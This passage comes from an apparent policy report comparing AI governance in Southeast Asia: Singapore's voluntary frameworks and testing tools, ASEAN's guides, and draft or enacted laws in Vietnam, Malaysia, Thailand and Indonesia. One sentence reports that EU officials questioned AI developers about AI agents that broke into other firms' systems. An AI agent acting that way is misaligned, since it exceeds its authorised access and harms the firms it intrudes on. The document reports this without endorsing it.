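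The second edition came with a self-assessment guide, which turns the framework into a questionnaire, and a compendium of companies that had put the framework into practice. PDPC's *Second Edition of Model AI Governance Framework Now Available* (2020) credits the World Economic Forum as its partner on the questionnaire.

AI Verify, a software toolkit that Singapore launched in 2022, lets a firm check its AI system against principles such as fairness and accountability. The firm loads its model and a set of test data on its own computers, and the software runs technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness. A fairness test, for instance, compares the system's results for men and women. Software can't measure accountability or human-centricity, so for these principles the firm works through a list of process checks and supplies documents as evidence. The toolkit then produces a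 report. There is no pass mark, and the firm chooses who sees the results.

The original toolkit handled systems that classify or predict but could not test a chatbot, so Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its industry partners built Project Moonshot in 2024. The *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (ASEAN, 2025) describes how Moonshot puts standard sets of questions to a language model and scores the answers. Moonshot also automates red-teaming (trying to provoke harmful output) by generating hostile prompts to suit the model. A hospital choosing between two chatbots could run both through Moonshot and compare the reports.

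Singapore's framework for generative AI, also from 2024, extended the advice to the developers of the underlying models. It covers nine topics, including incident reporting, outside testing, security, and research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, known as alignment. It proposes that developers disclose their safety measures in a standard form, like the ingredients list on food packaging. It also suggests that developers and the firms that build on their models share responsibility according to how much control each has.

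In January 2026 IMDA added a framework for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as email or payment systems. It advises firms to limit what data and tools an agent can reach, decide which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. For example, a firm might let an agent prepare all payments to suppliers but have an employee approve the large ones.

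### ASEAN's guides beside Singapore's texts

Singapore led the work on ASEAN's first guide from August 2022 to February 2024, according to IMDA's project entry in ITU's *The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. IMDA wrote the entry for a prize competition, so it had good reason to emphasize its own role, but the guide's text supports the claim. The table compares ASEAN (2024) with the Singaporean material.

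| Element | Singapore | ASEAN's guide of February 2024 | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Two in the framework; more in AI Verify | Seven | Broad overlap |
| Structure | Four parts | The same four, under almost identical headings | Very close |
| Human involvement | Three levels, set by the likelihood and severity of harm | The same three levels, set the same way | Very close |
| Self-assessment | PDPC's questionnaire of 2020 | A risk assessment template that ASEAN adapted from it | Acknowledged borrowing |
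| Testing | AI Verify | AI Verify as an example of a useful tool | Same tool |
| Case studies | A compendium of companies | Six organisations, half of them Singaporean, and a plan for a regional compendium | Close |

ASEAN's seven principles are the weakest evidence for this view. They are transparency and explainability; fairness and equity; security and safety; human-centricity; privacy and data governance; accountability and integrity; and robustness and reliability. AI Verify has a test or process check for each, which fits the idea that Singapore supplied them. But similar lists circulated well before 2024, and *Emerging Ethical AI Governance in Southeast Asia through Global and Regional Frameworks* (Smerchuar, 2026) traces ASEAN's principles to UNESCO and the OECD.

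Similarities in structure and wording are stronger evidence of Singapore's influence on ASEAN. The law firm Linklaters compared the two documents in *Association of Southeast Asian Nations provides guidance on AI governance and ethics* and found the same core components in both. ASEAN also adopted Singapore's unusual phrase "human-over-the-loop", whereas the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, which the drafters also consulted, use "human-on-the-loop". Similar evidence linked Vietnam's exception for artistic works to the EU.

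But Singapore did not write the guide alone. IMDA's entry also lists policy documents from Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand among the guide's sources, along with Chinese, Japanese, British and American ones. The contributors included the EU, China, the ride-hailing company Gojek, and BSA, the software association that later lobbied Thailand over its draft law.

The 2025 supplement follows Singapore even more closely. It covers the same nine topics as Singapore's framework for generative AI, in the same order, and repeats the framework's comparison with food labels. It lists five reference documents from Singapore and none from any other ASEAN member state.

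ASEAN changed Singapore's advice, however. Singapore addressed developers and other companies as well as policymakers, whereas ASEAN wrote the supplement's recommendations for regional policymakers and left out national governments. The supplement therefore often suggests that ASEAN explore a practice that Singapore urges developers to adopt. On incident reporting, for example, it proposes "a common understanding" of what an incident is and how organisations might record one, but it doesn't name an authority to receive the reports or set a deadline for them.

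ASEAN gives the most dangerous abilities of AI models one page, under a heading that marks them "for future consideration". It mentions help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, loss of human control, and systems that pursue harmful goals. It describes a "broad consensus that current technology does not have the capability" to pose a risk of loss of control. That judgement looks weaker now, because by autumn 2026 EU officials were questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other firms' systems.

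The supplement touches on four of the seven frontier safety provisions: testing, risk mitigation, incident reporting and security. It has no category for the most capable models, no duty to notify an authority, and no powers over developers. The 2024 guide has even less, because it covers only "traditional" AI, meaning systems that predict or recommend, and leaves generative AI for later.

Brunei shows how a regional text can become a national one. Its 2025 guide is voluntary and has almost the same title as ASEAN's. A small government with few AI specialists saves a good deal of work by starting from a text it has already helped to approve. The similar titles suggest that Brunei's drafters started from the ASEAN guide, though they are weak evidence that the contents are similar.

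### The EU's campaign of 2023

Southeast Asian governments had heard the EU's case by the time they approved the guide. In 2023 the EU and its member states sent officials to at least ten Asian countries, including Singapore and the Philippines, to argue for rules like those in the proposed AI Act. BusinessWorld's *EU’s AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asian countries*, a Reuters report, quotes the Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, who wanted the EU's rules "copied, applicable and mirrored" abroad, as had happened with data protection. Seven people close to the talks called the response lukewarm. A Singaporean official said Singapore preferred to see how the technology developed first, and officials from Singapore and the Philippines worried that hasty rules would stifle innovation.

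That October, Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* described a confidential draft of ASEAN's guide. The draft had no category of unacceptable risk, so it would not have banned any use of AI. It advised companies to assess risks and train staff but left the specifics to them and to local regulators. It also advised companies to consider cultural differences. ASEAN had sent the draft to Meta, IBM and Google for comment, and an IBM executive welcomed how closely it followed a voluntary American framework. The final guide has minimal, medium and high risk levels but still bans no uses.

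In *ASEAN’s Approach to AI Governance*, Wang points out that no public information shows that any Chinese company received the draft, although China is ASEAN's largest trading partner. Wang suspects that worries about data security were part of the reason.

The episode supports the view that Singapore sets the pattern, since governments that knew what the EU was offering chose something much closer to Singapore's advice. But ASEAN cannot make law, so its guide would have been voluntary whoever led the drafting. The member states also had their own reasons to keep it loose. They range from liberal democracies to one-party states, and DW's *AI regulations* (2024) reports that analysts think their different laws on censorship and intellectual property make it hard to agree on common content rules. Kan Min Yen, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, told DW that the region's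 rules were "less specific" than the EU's rather than loose.

The EU's efforts eventually had some success. Senior officials in three ASEAN countries told Reuters in October 2023 that the EU had been too quick to push for regulation, but two years later Vietnam borrowed heavily from the EU in its own AI law.

### How voluntary guidance can bind a bank

Advice has more force when it comes from an authority that can cause problems for those who ignore it. In 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which licenses the country's banks, reviewed how selected banks managed AI and published the good practices it found. Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, explains why banks take such a paper seriously even though MAS can't fine them for departing from it.

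The paper describes what inspectors will expect to see at banks. A bank should know what its AI systems do, test them before and after they go live, ask suppliers to report changes to their models, and keep records of all this. When MAS inspects the bank, it can compare these records with the published practices and factor the result into the bank's risk profile. A poor result can lead to closer scrutiny. If a Singaporean bank buys a credit-scoring model from a Californian company, for example, it cannot simply show inspectors the supplier's test results, because MAS expects it to check that the model works for its own customers.

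MAS went further in November 2025, when it proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. Under the proposal, boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses, judge how much harm each use could do, and set its controls accordingly. Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence, but here too MAS can consider how well an institution follows them when assessing the institution's risk.

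Other countries could copy this method without passing an AI law, and Indonesia may have begun to. Its banking regulator has issued guidance on AI governance for banks, as Kashyap notes. The force of that guidance depends on whether inspectors ask about it.

The method works only on licensed firms. No government in the region licenses AI developers, so inspectors cannot visit them with a list of expectations. A bank can press its supplier for test results and notice of changes, and if the supplier refuses, the bank can limit its use of the model or buy another. That gives developers a commercial reason to disclose more. But the bank asks about loans and fraud, and has no reason to find out whether the same model could help someone build a weapon.

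### How many firms follow the guides

Outside finance, there is little evidence that companies follow the guides. The clearest figure is nearly seven years old. According to the announcement in CUJO AI's *Singapore and World Economic Forum Driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020), fifteen global companies had adopted Singapore's framework when its second edition came out in January 2020. The AI Verify Foundation, which develops the toolkits, has more than 150 member organisations, but a company can join without testing anything. ASEAN writes that industry is "actively" using Moonshot but gives no figures.

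There is no figure for how many companies follow ASEAN's own guides. The 2025 supplement does not say how many had adopted the 2024 guide, and companies needn't tell anyone that they follow either document, so there is no register to count from. The case studies are not good evidence of adoption either. Accenture's responsible AI programme, which the supplement presents as a model, has trained some 750,000 employees, but the company started it in 2022, two years before ASEAN published either document. Accenture was already doing much of what ASEAN recommends, and would probably have done so without the guide.

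Governments have adopted the principles faster than they have built institutions to support them. Smerchuar compared policy documents from Singapore, Vietnam, Indonesia and Thailand and found that all four had adopted the core principles, most consistently transparency, privacy and fairness. Accountability, human oversight and risk management had weaker institutional support, especially in Indonesia and Thailand. Smerchuar rated documents rather than conduct, so practice may lag further behind.

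### Laws built over the guides

Malaysia is about to join Vietnam and Thailand in writing an AI law. Its digital minister told parliament in October 2026 that an AI Governance Bill would arrive early in 2027 and complement existing sector-specific laws, as Kashyap reports. In September, Indonesia's president had still not signed the country's two presidential regulations, on an AI roadmap and on ethics.

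The view is wrong if it means that Southeast Asian governments will follow Singapore in doing without an AI law. Vietnam has already passed one, and Malaysia and Thailand may soon do so too. The prediction was risky even in February 2024, when Josh Lee of the Future of Privacy Forum told DW that ASEAN's members had not ruled out comprehensive laws like the EU's and would watch how the AI Act worked in practice.

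A more modest claim is that the ASEAN guides remain a shared minimum and national laws build on them. The guides allow for this. ASEAN invites national authorities to consult the 2024 guide when they write policy, and states that nothing in it replaces national law. Vietnam, which helped write both guides, did not depart from them by passing a statute.

It is harder to show that Vietnam built on them. Its law has three risk levels, as the ASEAN guide does, but the levels measure different things. ASEAN's medium level depends on how likely and severe the harm is, while Vietnam's is about deception.

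Human review is a closer match, since it matters to Vietnam's high-risk list as well as to Singapore and ASEAN. But Singapore and ASEAN use human control to reduce the risk from a system that a firm has already judged risky, while in Vietnam it can take the system out of the high-risk tier. European data protection law also treats fully automated decisions as a special case, so Vietnam could have taken the idea from there.

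Calling the guides a "minimum" also overstates their force, because nobody has to meet them. A company in Laos or Myanmar, where the government has no AI instrument of its own, can ignore both guides without consequence. Timor-Leste joined ASEAN in October 2025, after the other ten members had approved them. The guides work better as a common vocabulary. A regulator in Manila and a bank in Jakarta can use the same terms for the same risks, and a government that wants to write its own guide has a text to start from. Singapore has had more of this influence than any other member, but shared terms don't settle whether a country makes its rules binding.

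The region has also had a chance to replace the voluntary guides with something stricter. In January 2024 Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives, said that his country would propose a legal framework for AI to ASEAN when it chaired the bloc in 2026. Wang linked the plan to fears for the Philippine outsourcing industry, which makes up 7.5 percent of the economy. Generative AI could replace an estimated 1.6 million of its workers. Halfway through the Philippines' year as chair, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, praised the country's work on the adoption of AI by small businesses rather than on a legal framework.

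Singapore takes over the chair in 2027 and intends to continue that work. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reports that Teo promised more investment in shared language models, governance toolkits and training, as well as easier movement of data between countries and closer alignment of national approaches to AI governance. Teo also warned against a narrow idea of "AI sovereignty" in which each country tries to own everything from chips to applications.

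Alignment could let firms use Singapore's tools to help comply with other countries' laws. Vietnam's decree already accepts documentation that follows equivalent international standards. If Vietnam accepted an AI Verify report as part of that documentation, a firm could use Singapore's voluntary test to help meet a binding duty in Vietnam.

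## The view that each country assembles its own mix

Vietnam's law has risk tiers from Europe and might one day accept a test report from Singapore, so neither the copying view nor the Singapore view describes it well. A third view is that such mixtures are normal, because governments combine concepts from several foreign sources to suit their own laws, institutions and aims. Legal scholars call this selective adaptation. On this view, no government has to choose between the EU and Singapore, so it makes little sense to ask which of them is winning.

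Governments have political reasons to mix rules from different powers. Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) describes how ASEAN engages American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at the same time so that no single power dominates. A government that copied one power's entire law would give up some of that independence. It might also lack the institutions the law depends on. The EU Act, for example, relies partly on certification bodies that already check machinery and medical devices, and a country without such bodies has to build them or change the rule.

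The view also explains some facts that the copying view doesn't easily explain. Thailand started close to the EU text and moved away from it once officials decided it didn't fit, and Vietnam's minister named three foreign models for a single law.

### Liu's comparison of four countries

Han-Wei Liu, a legal scholar at Singapore Management University, makes the fullest case for selective adaptation in *Global Norms, Diverse Paths*, a forthcoming law review article whose argument appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (2026). Liu objects to treating the region as a "rule-taker" that absorbs whatever larger powers produce. The article compares Vietnam's statute, Thailand's draft bill, Malaysia's proposed framework and Singapore's arrangements. It uses the EU AI Act as a reference point but does not assume that a law is inadequate because it differs.

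Singapore is in the comparison even though it has no AI statute. Liu calls its approach the "adjacent-law model", in which voluntary AI frameworks exist alongside general and sectoral laws that already bind firms. For example, if a Singaporean bank misuses customers' data in an AI system, privacy law applies whether or not the bank follows the AI frameworks.

Liu finds that the four countries agree on principles. The ASEAN guides overlap heavily with texts from the OECD, UNESCO, the UN General Assembly and APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, and Liu treats them as a voluntary baseline that each country builds on. The countries differ sharply on scope, risk classification, the design of institutions, liability, and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test a system under a regulator's supervision. On liability, for example, Vietnam makes deployers of high-risk systems pay for harm even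 when nobody broke a rule, while Thailand's draft puts unlimited liability on a foreign provider's local coordinator in some cases.

Liu concludes from this that none of the four reproduces the EU framework and that each recombines shared concepts according to its legal traditions, institutions and development priorities. The evidence therefore favours selective adaptation over the wholesale copying that strong versions of the Brussels effect predict. The claim that none of them copied the whole EU Act is much easier to establish than the claim that local circumstances shaped each mix. Comparing texts can show that a change suits a country's circumstances, but showing that those circumstances caused the change requires evidence about the drafting.

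Liu also finds that governments use the laws as industrial policy. Vietnam, Thailand and Malaysia all combine risk controls with state-led efforts to build an AI industry, in different proportions. Singapore pursues similar aims through strategies and public investment outside any AI statute. This is some of the best evidence that each country assembles its own mix, because Vietnam's start-up vouchers can't have come from the EU's risk tiers.

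According to Liu, having a dedicated AI act is not a reliable measure of a country's capacity to govern AI, since a country with extensive existing laws and technically capable regulators may manage without one. Much of ASEAN does not meet that condition. If Laos copied Singapore's AI frameworks, it would still lack Singapore's privacy regulator and bank inspectors.

Liu expects the next difficulty to be making the national regimes work together, particularly as ASEAN's members join competing international groupings on AI and supply-chain security. "Trustworthy" may then come to mean two things. The governance frameworks use it for a system that is transparent and properly overseen, but in supply-chain policy it can refer to the country a system comes from. A Chinese model could therefore pass every test for bias and still be considered untrustworthy because of its origin.

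### Norm localisation

Accounts like Liu's can draw on an older theory from international relations, which Amitav Acharya set out in 2004 in *How Ideas Spread*, an article about ASEAN's security diplomacy. Smerchuar's study of AI policy in four ASEAN countries cites the article. Acharya objected to accounts in which good global norms arrive from outside and defeat bad local ones. He argued that local beliefs are often legitimate too, and that they affect which foreign ideas people accept.

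Acharya calls the usual outcome localisation. It starts with resistance, when people see a foreign idea as a threat to existing practice. Then some respected local figures decide the idea could be useful and present it in familiar terms. They prune the parts that clash with local practice and graft the rest onto existing institutions. If this works, the institutions end up stronger, and the idea acquires local features that its foreign authors didn't intend.

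Acharya tested this on two ideas that reached ASEAN in the 1990s. One was cooperative security, the notion that states become safer by talking regularly with rivals as well as allies. ASEAN accepted a version of it and created the ASEAN Regional Forum in 1994, extending its habit of informal consultation to outside powers. The other was that states may intervene in a neighbour's affairs on humanitarian grounds. When Thailand proposed a mild form of this in 1998, most members refused because it clashed with ASEAN's rule against interference and would have weakened an institution they valued.

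Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a foreign rule is most likely to be adopted when it gives existing ministries and regulators something useful to do. Risk tiers meet that condition easily, because a transport ministry can supervise AI in transport and a central bank can supervise AI in lending. Most governments have no agency so clearly suited to enforcing rules on the most capable models. The legal texts can confirm or refute this prediction.

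### Malaysia's consultation paper

Malaysia is at an early stage of assembling its mix. On 10 July 2026 its National AI Office (NAIO) published a consultation paper on an AI Governance Bill and gave the public three weeks to respond. The paper describes what the Bill should contain, so the details below are proposals, not statutory wording. In October the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said that high-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026).

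A central AI authority would maintain the risk framework, supervise assessments, investigate incidents and issue directions to reduce risks. It would also train officials and run sandboxes. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), the authority could appoint "sectoral leads" and delegate powers to them, including the power to write sector-specific codes. Baker McKenzie adds that the leads would be bodies with enough legal authority, technical expertise and capacity of their own. Acharya's theory would predict this arrangement, since it adds a new body without taking work from the existing regulators.

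Developers and deployers would have to show "due regard" for five principles: human dignity, transparency and explainability, accountability, safety and security, and responsible data governance. Each has a counterpart among ASEAN's seven principles. Their legal force would change, because firms would have to apply them actively, in proportion to what a system does and whom it affects. The phrase "due regard" will be familiar to lawyers in Malaysia, which has a common-law system, because British equality law places a duty of the same name on public bodies.

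The risk framework starts from four harms, which the authority could treat as a baseline and add to:

- death
- bodily injury
- unlawful deprivation of a fundamental liberty under the Federal Constitution
- breach of any written law

NAIO then proposes three tiers. The top tier, "unacceptable risk", covers systems that someone develops or deploys with intent to cause harm, and the law would prohibit them. A system is high-risk if it creates a risk of harm that nobody intends. Its developers and deployers would have to assess risks, keep documentation, provide human oversight and monitor the system. A system with no foreseeable material harm is low-risk and would require only due regard for the principles.

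Malaysia's proposed top tier resembles the EU's list of banned practices, but it depends on a system's purpose. The EU's ban on manipulation covers systems with a harmful effect as well as those with a harmful purpose. If a city scored its residents' behaviour in the sincere belief that this helped them, the system would fall outside Malaysia's top tier, although the EU might well ban it as social scoring. A program that imitates a relative's voice to steal money would be unacceptable in Malaysia, however crude the technology. Fraud is already a crime, so the prohibition would add little in that case beyond whatever powers the authority gains over the program's maker.

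Intent is also hard to prove, and it is a poor criterion for some technologies, such as general-purpose models. Their developers rarely intend any particular harm, however dangerous the models' abilities, so these models could hardly ever reach Malaysia's top tier.

The middle tier, by contrast, is too broad if read literally. Breaking any written law counts as harm, and almost any software could contribute to some breach, so a great many systems would be high-risk. NAIO would narrow the tier by considering how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether it can be undone. How many systems remain high-risk will depend largely on how the authority weighs these factors.

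Malaysia's proposal for incident reporting is broader than the EU's rule for high-risk systems, which covers incidents that lead to serious harm. Malaysia would also count failures, misuse and unexpected effects that could have caused harm but did not. If a hospital's software recommended ten times the right dose and a nurse noticed in time, the hospital or the developer would still report the event, including its cause and the remedy. Members of the public could also complain to the authority. Near misses are far more common than accidents, so a regulator can spot a pattern earlier if firms report them.

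Gobind told parliament on 24 November that reports would help the government identify emerging weaknesses and that the Bill's mechanisms would connect with existing sectoral channels. According to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026), the government was also working on crisis protocols, partly because AI companions could make children emotionally dependent. The government intends to involve the health ministry and the ministry for women, family and community development.

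### How foreign rules reached the Malaysian drafters

Before the consultation, MyDIGITAL, a government corporation, invited consultants to advise on the Bill and help draft it. Proposals under its *Request for Proposal (RFP): The Development of the AI Governance Bill* were due by 14 April 2026. The consultants were to provide "international comparative analysis", find gaps in Malaysian law and engage a law firm for comparative legal work. MyDIGITAL also asked for experience in benchmarking against other countries and in "risk-based classification".

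This is a fairly common way for foreign rules to enter a country, and it needs no pressure from Brussels. A consultant with a few months compares the best-known laws, and their categories end up in the draft. The request for expertise in risk-based classification suggests that officials already favoured a risk-based law three months before they asked the public about one. The notice doesn't show which foreign laws the winning firm compared or how much of its advice NAIO took.

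The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, presented the Bill as home-grown, saying in The Sun Daily's *AI Governance Bill to prioritise ethics, accountability* (2026) that citizens' rights and moral considerations would get special attention and that this "may differ from Western practices". The contrast is unpersuasive for the EU, whose Act requires some deployers to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights and includes several bans meant to protect those rights. The reference to liberties in the Federal Constitution is specifically Malaysian, but European drafters would recognise the protection of rights as a category.

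### Indonesia and the Philippines

Indonesia is a useful check on Liu's argument because it was not one of the four countries in the comparison. The government has drafted two presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and one containing a national roadmap for 2026–2029. *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (Juwita, 2026) reported in June that the digital ministry had sent both to the State Secretariat, which prepares documents for the president. By late July the other ministries had cleared them and they needed only the president's approval, according to MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026).

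The president has apparently signed neither text, so both count as drafts. Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026) reports that the deputy digital minister, Nezar Patria, said in mid-September that the government was still preparing the ethics rules. No signature had been announced by early December.

According to Fitrianggraeni and Putri, of the law firm Anggraeni and Partners, the ethics draft names Pancasila, the five principles of Indonesia's state philosophy, as the moral foundation of AI development and builds on a 2023 ministerial circular on AI ethics. It sorts uses of AI into unacceptable, high and low risk. Companies would stress-test their systems and report incidents in a standard form. They would also have to assess themselves regularly with questionnaires about bias, transparency and privacy, and send the results to a ministry.

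Each of these parts has a plausible source. The "unacceptable" risk category comes from the EU's approach, and ASEAN's guide left it out. The questionnaire resembles Singapore's self-assessment guide, except that no ministry in Singapore collects the answers. Pancasila is Indonesian. The resemblances don't prove where the drafters found the first two parts, but they are easier to explain if the drafters mixed sources than if they followed one model.

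The roadmap also supports Liu's point about industrial policy. *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs* (Widianto, 2026) reports that the roadmap sets out how ministries and regional governments should adopt AI and aims at growth "especially in the president's priority programs", which include a $15 billion free meals scheme. Nezar defended the short planning period by saying that a ten-year policy could not keep up with the technology.

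Outside observers disagree about whether this is enough. Heru Sutadi, who runs a technology policy institute in Jakarta, said in Antara News' *Indonesia's AI policies align with global trends, observer says* (2026) that Indonesia was heading in the right direction but needed to strengthen technical standards and AI audits. The Jakarta Post's editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) argued that executive orders and decrees alone were not enough for such a consequential technology.

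Some members of parliament want a statute too. In November a parliamentary commission proposed adding an AI bill to the legislative programme for 2027. The chair of the legislation body replied that the bill would need a completed academic study to join the short-term list and would otherwise have to wait for the medium term. *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* (Putra, 2026) reports that the commission's deputy chair, Dave Laksono, felt Indonesia was falling behind and counted Malaysia and Singapore among the countries that already had detailed AI legislation. Neither country has such legislation; Malaysia has a consultation paper and Singapore has voluntary frameworks. A legislature that wants a law because it thinks its neighbours have one is responding to their reputation at least as much as to domestic needs, which selective adaptation doesn't explain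 very well.

There is less evidence from the Philippines. Its main AI instrument is still a voluntary roadmap, though legislators have filed bills. Senator Pia Cayetano's Senate Bill 25, from 2025, would create a national AI commission. Individual legislators can file bills without the government's support, so a bill shows what its author wants but is weak evidence of what the country will adopt.

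### One loan-scoring tool under five sets of rules

A hypothetical loan-scoring tool shows how much the mixes differ in practice. An American company trains a general-purpose model. A local software firm adapts it to score personal loan applications and sells the tool to a bank under the firm's own name. A loan officer at the bank approves each decision. After six months, the bank discovers that the tool has been marking down applicants from one province because its data on them was poor.

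| Rules | Is the tool high-risk? | Who must test it? | Who answers for failure? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with or without the loan officer | The software firm assesses its own product | The firm for the design, the bank for its use of the tool | Enacted; high-risk duties deferred to December 2027 |
| Vietnam's AI law | Only if the tool decides on credit autonomously | If high-risk, the firm or an outside body, as the list specifies | If high-risk, the bank compensates borrowers even without fault | In force; most listed systems must comply by March 2027 |
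| Thailand's draft | Not unless a royal decree designates it | Nobody, unless a decree designates it or it counts as generative AI | Mostly general law; a foreign provider's coordinator in some cases | Drafted |
| Malaysia's proposal | Uncertain; it depends on whether the harm fits the list | If high-risk, the firm and the bank share the duties | Whoever controlled the part that failed | Announced |
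| Singapore's guidance | No such legal category; the bank rates the risk | The bank | The bank, to its supervisor | Voluntary, with further guidelines proposed |

Under the EU Act, the software firm would have to check its data before sale, when it should have noticed the province. The bank would have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it and supervise it afterwards. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) lists documentation and information for downstream providers among the duties of model developers. The American company must therefore tell the software firm what the model can do, and that duty already applies. The Act can lead to fines, but a rejected applicant would have to seek compensation under other laws.

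In Vietnam, the bank's liability depends on whether the loan officer actually reviews each case. If the officer approves hundreds of scores a day without reading the files, an inspector could conclude that the tool decides alone, and the bank would owe compensation even if it had followed every rule.

Thailand's draft lists sectors such as health, energy and transport in its high-risk tier but not banking, so the main duties would not apply to the tool unless a later decree added it. If the tool counted as generative AI, its developer would have to carry out a risk assessment. The draft also bans large-scale discrimination based on irrelevant data, but the ban would not help the applicants if the data about their province was relevant but of poor quality.

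Malaysia's answer is the hardest to predict. An unfair loan refusal is not death, injury or loss of liberty, so it would count as harm only if it broke a written law or the authority extended the list. If it did count, the definitions would cover everyone involved, because NAIO's "developer" includes anyone who trains or adapts a model. The American company, the software firm and the bank would each have duties in proportion to their control. They might also have to report the mistake if the bank had caught it before sending out any refusals.

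Singapore would expect the bank to answer for the fault. If the bank had tested the tool on its own customers, as the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) expects, and compared the results by province, it would probably have found the problem. The software firm would be accountable to the bank under their contract, but the American company might not be accountable to anyone.

Liu is clearly right about risk classification. The same tool gets a yes, a probable no, a maybe or no category at all, depending on the rules applied, even though all five sets of rules refer to risk, transparency and human oversight. Counting shared words would badly overestimate how much the rules agree.

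The countries in the table differ less on testing. Where testing is required, the duty falls mainly on the companies that sell or use the tool. Vietnam can require testing by an outside body for particular systems, and Malaysia's authority would supervise assessments, but no government in the table would routinely do the testing itself. Several small governments chose the method that needs the fewest public experts. That may be a sensible adaptation, but we would expect the same pattern if none of them had much choice.

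### What would count against selective adaptation

Countries have different courts and ministries, so none copies a long foreign statute word for word. If every text that differs from the EU Act counts as selective adaptation, the view can't be wrong, and we learn very little from it. Liu avoids part of this problem by arguing only against "strong" accounts of the Brussels effect. But someone could accept everything in Liu's comparison and still hold a weaker copying view, in which Vietnam took the EU's structure and filled it with Vietnamese content.

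Acharya's theory is easier to test because it allows for other outcomes. Local actors can reject a foreign idea, as ASEAN did with humanitarian intervention, or the idea can displace local practice. Displacement here would mean a new EU-style authority taking over supervision from existing regulators. Malaysia's sectoral leads and Thailand's sector regulators are evidence that this isn't happening in either country.

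If selective adaptation is to explain a law and not just describe it, the law's differences from the foreign model should follow from domestic conditions that one could have named in advance. Vietnam's ban on fake content that threatens social order meets this standard, since a one-party state could be expected to add it. The EU-style exception for artistic works does not, because nothing about Vietnam's circumstances obviously requires it. A law full of such clauses would look much more like copying than adaptation. References to procedures or institutions that the country lacks would be even stronger evidence of copying.

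The view would also be less plausible if countries with different legal systems kept making the same changes. Malaysia is a federation with common-law courts, and Indonesia is a unitary republic in the civil-law tradition, yet both propose to sort AI into unacceptable, high and low risk. A common source, or a look at each other's drafts, explains that match better than domestic legal tradition does. The match may be shallow, because Malaysia's unacceptable-risk tier depends on intent and Indonesia's may not.

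Drafting records could test this view better than any comparison of final texts. They might show that officials weighed several foreign laws and changed them for stated reasons, as ETDA said it did in Thailand, or that officials dropped a duty because nobody could enforce it or because a large supplier objected. Juwita writes that the Indonesian government was under pressure from American technology companies just as the two regulations neared completion. If that pressure changed the drafts, the regulations would still be a mixture, but not one that Indonesia assembled to suit its own aims.

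The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, sketches three futures for the region: ASEAN's soft principles mature into common norms, members align separately with the EU, the United States or China, or the approaches form hybrids. Selective adaptation predicts lasting hybrids, and Malaysia's Bill should help test that prediction. If NAIO replaces the Bill's test of intent with the EU's list of banned practices, and its four harms with a list of uses like hiring and credit, the original design will look like a step toward the EU model. Thailand has so far moved away from that model.

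Even lasting hybrids would not show that the region influences the rules, since a government can choose freely among rules that others wrote. CSIS warns that ASEAN could become "a recipient of norms set elsewhere" because it has not taken part as a bloc in bodies such as the OECD's partnership on AI. Liu, by contrast, calls the ASEAN states "active participants" with distinctive designs. The designs are distinctive, but their influence would be clearer if a government outside the region borrowed one, such as Malaysia's test of intent or Vietnam's list of 46 systems.

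Selective adaptation would have the most trouble explaining an omission that all the countries share, because different institutions and priorities should lead to different choices about what to leave out. If Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia all leave out the same part of the EU Act, the cause is more likely something they have in common, such as a shortage of people who can test AI models, the lack of a domestic frontier developer, or having started from an EU proposal that did not yet contain the rules on models.

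## What happened when data protection law spread through the region

Most AI rules in the region are too new to show whether governments copy the EU, follow Singapore or combine approaches. But data protection law, which controls how organisations use information about people, has a record of more than a decade. No Southeast Asian country had a general data protection law before 2010, according to Drew Network Asia's *ASEAN Guide to Data Protection & Cybersecurity*. Malaysia, Singapore and the Philippines passed theirs in the early 2010s, and Thailand, Indonesia, Vietnam and Brunei followed.

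The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 and has applied it since May 2018. The region's first three data protection laws predate its adoption, so their drafters can't have copied it, though they could read the weaker 1995 EU directive that it replaced. Drafters of the later laws could work from the finished GDPR. Thailand's first drafts of AI rules, by contrast, came before the EU had agreed its rules on general-purpose models.

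### What the GDPR offered to copy

Six elements of the GDPR are easy to trace in other laws. People have the right to see their data, correct it, demand its deletion or take it to another company. An organisation needs a lawful ground for using the data, such as consent, a contract, a legal obligation or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own. If a breach puts people at risk, the organisation must tell the regulator within 72 hours.

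The regulator must be independent of the government and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR also limits transfers abroad. Data may go to a country whose protection the European Commission has found adequate. Otherwise the exporter needs a safeguard, such as standard contract clauses, or a narrow exception, such as the person's explicit consent.

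Some of these elements are much harder to adopt than others. A drafter can translate a list of rights, but an independent regulator needs a budget, trained staff and a government willing to give up some control. Without such a regulator, the rest of the law has little force.

### What four countries took

| Element | Thailand (2019) | Indonesia (2022) | Vietnam (2023 and 2025) | Malaysia (2010, amended 2024) |
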